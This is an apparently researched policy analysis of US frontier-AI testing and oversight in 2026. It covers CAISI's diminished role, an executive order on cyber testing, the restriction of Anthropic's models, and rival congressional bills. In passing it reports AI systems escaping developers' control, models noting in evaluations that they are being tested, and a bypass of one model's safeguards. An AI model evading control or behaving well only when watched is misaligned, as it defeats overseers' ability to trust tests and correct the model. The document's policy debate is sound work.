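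On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which created a second testing program, limited to hacking ability and led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order gives NIST's director only a consulting role and rules out using the program to create mandatory licensing.

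A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The report cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern could justify withholding details of what a model can attack, but it is a weaker reason to withhold summary scores.

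Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House on June 26 asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the halt and the leadership changes. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a task the AI Action Plan had given it.

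Since the partial halt, NIST has listed assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, along with guidance for evaluators. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST's list has no new assessment of an American model, so a buyer can learn more from CAISI about Chinese models than about the American ones it tests by agreement.

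On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. It used export-control powers, which do not depend on a testing agreement. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports Anthropic's account that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and no worse than those in models already on sale.

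CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly either gave officials a briefing on its abilities or received one, but Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision. In its account, the president's advisers, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick competed to decide the matter. The center played a similarly minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Much of this rests on reporting about private discussions, but none of the published explanations for the directive cites a CAISI finding.

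Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, which conflicts with Khanna's description of an ouster. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

In early August, an unnamed White House official said that the voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking ability was complete, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Outsiders cannot easily assess the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

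The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the framework because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centers, which take no money from the developers, to check the assessments. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

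In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported.

### Money and the White House

Reports of the center's budget differ mainly because they count different things. ABC News reported $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the UK institute receives. Transformer reported about $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years. It put the UK budget at almost six times that total. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reported that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

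In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The Burns episode makes that fear more plausible because it suggests that officials' opinion of one developer affected who could lead the testing of every developer's models.

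Supporters of the move argue that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money. The June directive gives their argument some support, because the people who decided it had the president's attention and CAISI did not. The UK institute also benefits from being close to power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the national cybersecurity agency. But influence inside government does little for buyers and the public if the center cannot publish its findings. An informal arrangement also gives staff no protection when their results are unwelcome.

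### Objections to voluntary testing

Safety advocates object that a developer can refuse or withdraw access, and that a company with a worrying model has the most reason to do so. The Congressional Research Service warned that the June order could leave gaps if major developers stay out, or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. The best reply is that voluntary agreements produced access quickly. AISI signed its first two agreements ten months after the Biden administration ordered its creation, and CAISI had agreements with five major developers by May 2026, when mandatory testing was still a proposal in Congress. Developers may also feel pressure to agree, since one that watched Anthropic lose two products in June might hesitate to refuse the government.

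Advocates also object that nobody has to act on the center's findings. Two days before the export-control directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Defenders of the present system answer that engineers speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent supports that, though fixing a security flaw is easy and protects the company's own customers. Withholding a model would be a far greater sacrifice, and there is no published case of a developer abandoning a release because of a finding from the center.

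The UK institute also has no regulatory powers, yet Transformer found that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by CAISI. Developers may not have listed everything CAISI told them, especially if it was classified. Still, the comparison suggests that a lack of money and staff explains some of CAISI's weakness, and Congress could provide both without making testing mandatory.

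Developers also replace models faster than standards can be written. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 and GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days later. The public comment period alone for the center's draft guidance on measuring uplift lasts 90 days. Testers can work before the guidance is finished, as the evaluation of V4 Pro shows. But until evaluators agree on methods, a developer can dispute an unfavorable result by pointing to a different test.

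The most difficult objection is that a test may miss dangerous behavior. During evaluations, some models output text saying that they are being tested, so their good behavior may not continue after release. This problem of construct validity supports the worry of Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, about writing rules too early, because a legal limit tied to an invalid test could block a harmless model and let a dangerous one through.

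Even without such limits, however, developers have faced arbitrary decisions. In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one weakness in Fable 5 was, and the government acted even though they had no agreed test or published threshold to settle the question.

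## Proposals in Congress to add legal powers

In December 2023, six weeks after the Biden administration ordered the creation of AISI, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the AI safety research the agency was preparing to fund. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists as signers chairman Frank Lucas, senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren, and four subcommittee leaders, including Jay Obernolte, a Republican who later sponsored several of the main AI bills.

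House lawmakers asked how NIST would award and oversee its new AI grant funding, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They also complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another instead of responding to outside critics, disagreed about basic definitions, published results that nobody could reproduce and used evaluations that lacked construct validity.

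The signers of this objection accepted NIST's measurement approach. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety to the same scientific standards as other federally funded research, and did not ask it to stop working on the subject. Ten weeks later, three of them joined a request for an additional $10 million for the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

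Their complaint also applies to legislation, since a law that relies on an invalid test will stop the wrong models. Keller and colleagues at the center have since criticized AI evaluations in general on similar grounds. Outside experts can help remedy this by criticizing published work, but that became harder when the administration paused the center's reports in 2026.

### Six proposals compared

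The main proposals in Congress differ in who would test frontier models and what could follow from a bad result.

| Proposal | Who tests | Must developers take part? | Who can block a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The center, inside NIST | No | Nobody | House Science Committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors, licensed by a center outside NIST | Yes | Auditors' recommendations do not bind developers | Sponsors broke it up into separate bills |
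| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Yes | Developers that refuse testing may not deploy | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organizations | Yes, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | July version in committee; one sponsor has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent private organizations | Yes | A Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Introduced December 3 |
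| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Commerce Secretary, if a release seems unacceptably dangerous | Draft text released December 2 |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

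### Writing the voluntary center into law

Obernolte's proposal for the center would keep most of the current arrangement. The text sent to the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish the center inside NIST for five years. The center could test models under voluntary agreements, but its director would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority.

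Transformer argued that a statute would help insulate the center from political influence. It would make the center harder to abolish, but the Commerce Department would still appoint the director, who could choose whether to publish an evaluation. Neither Collin Burns's removal nor the pause in public reports would have violated this law.

The bill includes an unusually broad confidentiality clause to encourage developers to be candid. If a developer gives the center information, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. Engineers would have less reason to hide a problem, but if they reported a dangerous flaw, an agency might be unable to use that information to restrict the model. A developer could also argue that the clause covers the center's own test results, because the testers needed access to the developer's model to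 produce them.

A less noticed provision would require the director to assess whether developers are adopting voluntary standards and what prevents them from doing so. The assessment could supply some evidence on adoption, which GAO found missing for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, and lets the center hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms. Obernolte called the money insufficient and proposed $100 million, which would slightly exceed the UK institute's budget. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he also proposed removing the limit on experts. He withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee approved the bill unanimously. Transformer's sources attributed the low figure to a procedural rule that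 prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

Other members of Congress want to give the center more work. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have it track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. More money would help with such tasks and might close some of the gap with the UK, but it would not give the center access to a model if the developer refused.

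### Licensing private auditors

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would move the center from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department, authorize $100 million for it, and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

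The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws. In the consumer group Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), J.B. Branch called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

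Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The revision narrowed the override of state laws and assigned licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed private organization would assess whether these developers' safety measures are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that involves a listed danger, such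 as a biological weapon or a loss of control, and that either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

This test requires an estimate of the probability of an unprecedented disaster, and evaluators have no established method for telling a 1% chance from a 10% chance. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits but could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if it is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails.

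Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, accepts that AI is hard to measure but sees this as a reason to use private verifiers. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Freedman argued that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world results, could adapt faster than fixed rules. The July text tries to create that accountability by taking away a verifier's license if the models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

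However, rare disasters are a poor way to discover careless verifiers. If a verifier approves five models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster every year, there is about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that none of them causes one in five years. The under secretary would therefore have to check the verifiers' work before anything went wrong. That requires the same expertise as testing models, so the government would still need a capable laboratory even with private auditing.

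The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders without waiting for a verifier if a catastrophic risk were present or impending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would also allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the bill. The White House has adopted part of the idea without a statute. Its SI Force, a group working on AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

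### Government testing and prior approval

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program in the Energy Department. The department runs the national laboratories and has long experience with classified work. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request. A company that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

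Under this bill, the Energy Department would gather evidence and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would not license individual models, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

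Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, with independent private organizations doing the testing. Schiff had already written in September that legislation was needed to require independent monitors for every developer. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compares leaving AI companies to regulate themselves with Congress's failure on social media.

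The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The center could also limit how fast a developer makes its models more capable, or require meaningful human oversight of AI research.

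Maloy made a modest case for the bill, saying that companies should "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use and that states should have room to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Two months earlier, Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

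The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If the bill became law in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, and developers may have replaced their models several times by then. Part of the delay may be unavoidable because standards must be written before the government can enforce them.

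### When a test is inconclusive

Suppose evaluators ask 80 novices to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and half of them can use a new model. Twelve of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with seven of the 40 without it. The estimated uplift is 12.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 31, so the model may help a great deal or not at all.

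A licensing system like MONITOR's would let the regulator withhold approval until the developer produced better evidence. The July FRONTIER text would require the Commerce Secretary to decide whether the result indicated an imminent catastrophic risk. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn would require the department to persuade a federal court, which it would probably fail to do with evidence this weak.

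The same measurement could therefore keep a model off the market under one law and allow its release under another. More participants would narrow the interval, but a developer may want to release the model before the larger study is finished. Congress would have to decide whether developers must prove that a model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous. A strict burden of proof could delay useful models for months if it falls on developers, or allow a dangerous model to be released if it falls on the government.

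### Whether testers should also enforce

NIST has a reasonable case for keeping enforcement outside the agency. If it could fine companies under a standard, developers might be less candid with it, and companies might be less willing to help write the standard.

Aviation offers some support for the worry about candor. In 1976, NASA began collecting confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others because many were reluctant to report to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could discipline them. NASA had technical credibility but no power over pilots' licenses.

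Safety advocates reply that voluntary access fails in the cases that matter most. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations, including Consumer Reports, told Senate leaders that companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards (ARI 2026). They asked for mandatory audits and for the government, not developers, to set the rules. The center's small part in the June decision on Anthropic's models supports their argument, since no law required officials to consider its findings.

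Congress can give an agency the power to demand evidence without the power to punish, though the dispute often conflates the two. NIST already has the power to demand evidence about building failures. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the World Trade Center collapsed, NIST's investigators can enter the site of a serious building failure and obtain evidence by subpoena, but they cannot impose penalties or rewrite a city's building code. NIST has kept working with the private committees that write those codes.

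Congress could similarly require frontier developers to give the center access while leaving another office to issue orders and fines. That seems a better fit for NIST than the SAFE AI Act's combination of embedded testing and power over developers' research. The analogy is limited because investigators usually arrive after a building has failed, while a model's testers need to find the danger before a failure. The office receiving the test results would also need a deadline for responding, or it could ignore them as easily as officials can now.

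Giving one agency the power to both examine and penalize companies can also work. Bank examiners spend long periods inside large banks, and their agencies can impose penalties. Confidentiality rules help keep discussions between examiners and banks candid. But in 2023, a Federal Reserve review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses and failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough, despite having the legal authority to do so.

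The choice of department also matters because Commerce exists partly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with delaying a profitable product. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered the Energy, State or War Department for the center instead. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national-security expertise, but moving the center there could separate its testers from NIST's specialists in statistics and standards.

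A smaller change would be a clearinghouse that collects evaluations by developers, universities and private laboratories and records how they were done, so that others could check the methods. The Science Committee has approved a related bill for a voluntary NIST program to track AI flaws, and the Federation of American Scientists wants independent research centers to check the government's assessments. Such arrangements would address the committee leaders' 2023 concerns about quality but would do little about a developer that withholds its results.

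### What developers want

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want federal legislation, but their proposals would constrain them in different ways. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed a pre-release requirement for frontier models, with assessments by private organizations. It also favored liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor for companies that followed the rules.

In an annotated version of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that the requirement would have force only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questioned the need for a new industry of assessors, suggesting that government testing could be faster and more independent because there were only about five frontier developers. It considered liability the hardest part to define, because OpenAI had stated the principle without turning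 it into a workable standard.

Anthropic's draft, which became public in October, was weaker than the July FRONTIER text in several respects. Private evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock, quoted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

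To block a model, the department would have to convince a court that it posed an imminent risk of a disaster on roughly the scale defined in FRONTIER. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

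Anthropic has an understandable interest in judicial review after the government restricted Fable 5 in June. A court could have required the government to explain why the model's weakness justified the restriction. But the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so it would have protected developers from more than arbitrary White House decisions. The company later said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated AI research.

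Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calling for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

### Regulatory capture and the case against new powers

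Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new competitor can, and they can offer regulators expertise and future jobs.

How far the charge applies depends on each bill's details. FRONTIER's strictest tier would exempt any company with less than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so it would burden the leading developers and spare most challengers. The under secretary could raise the financial thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies, but it might also exempt one that had built a dangerous model cheaply.

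A law can also favor incumbents by being too weak, especially if it prevents states from passing something stronger. Critics of Anthropic's October draft worried more about this than about burdening competitors. The FRONTIER revision, MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in force, making it harder for developers to use a federal law to avoid stricter state rules.

The Trump administration objects more broadly that heavy restrictions could damage US competitiveness, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. A slow licensing office could hold back American models while foreign open-weight models spread freely. Political appointees could also abuse a power to block releases, for instance by favoring one developer.

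The government is already stopping and delaying models. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR's licensing system as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach. A statute could require officials to give evidence, meet a deadline and face an appeal.
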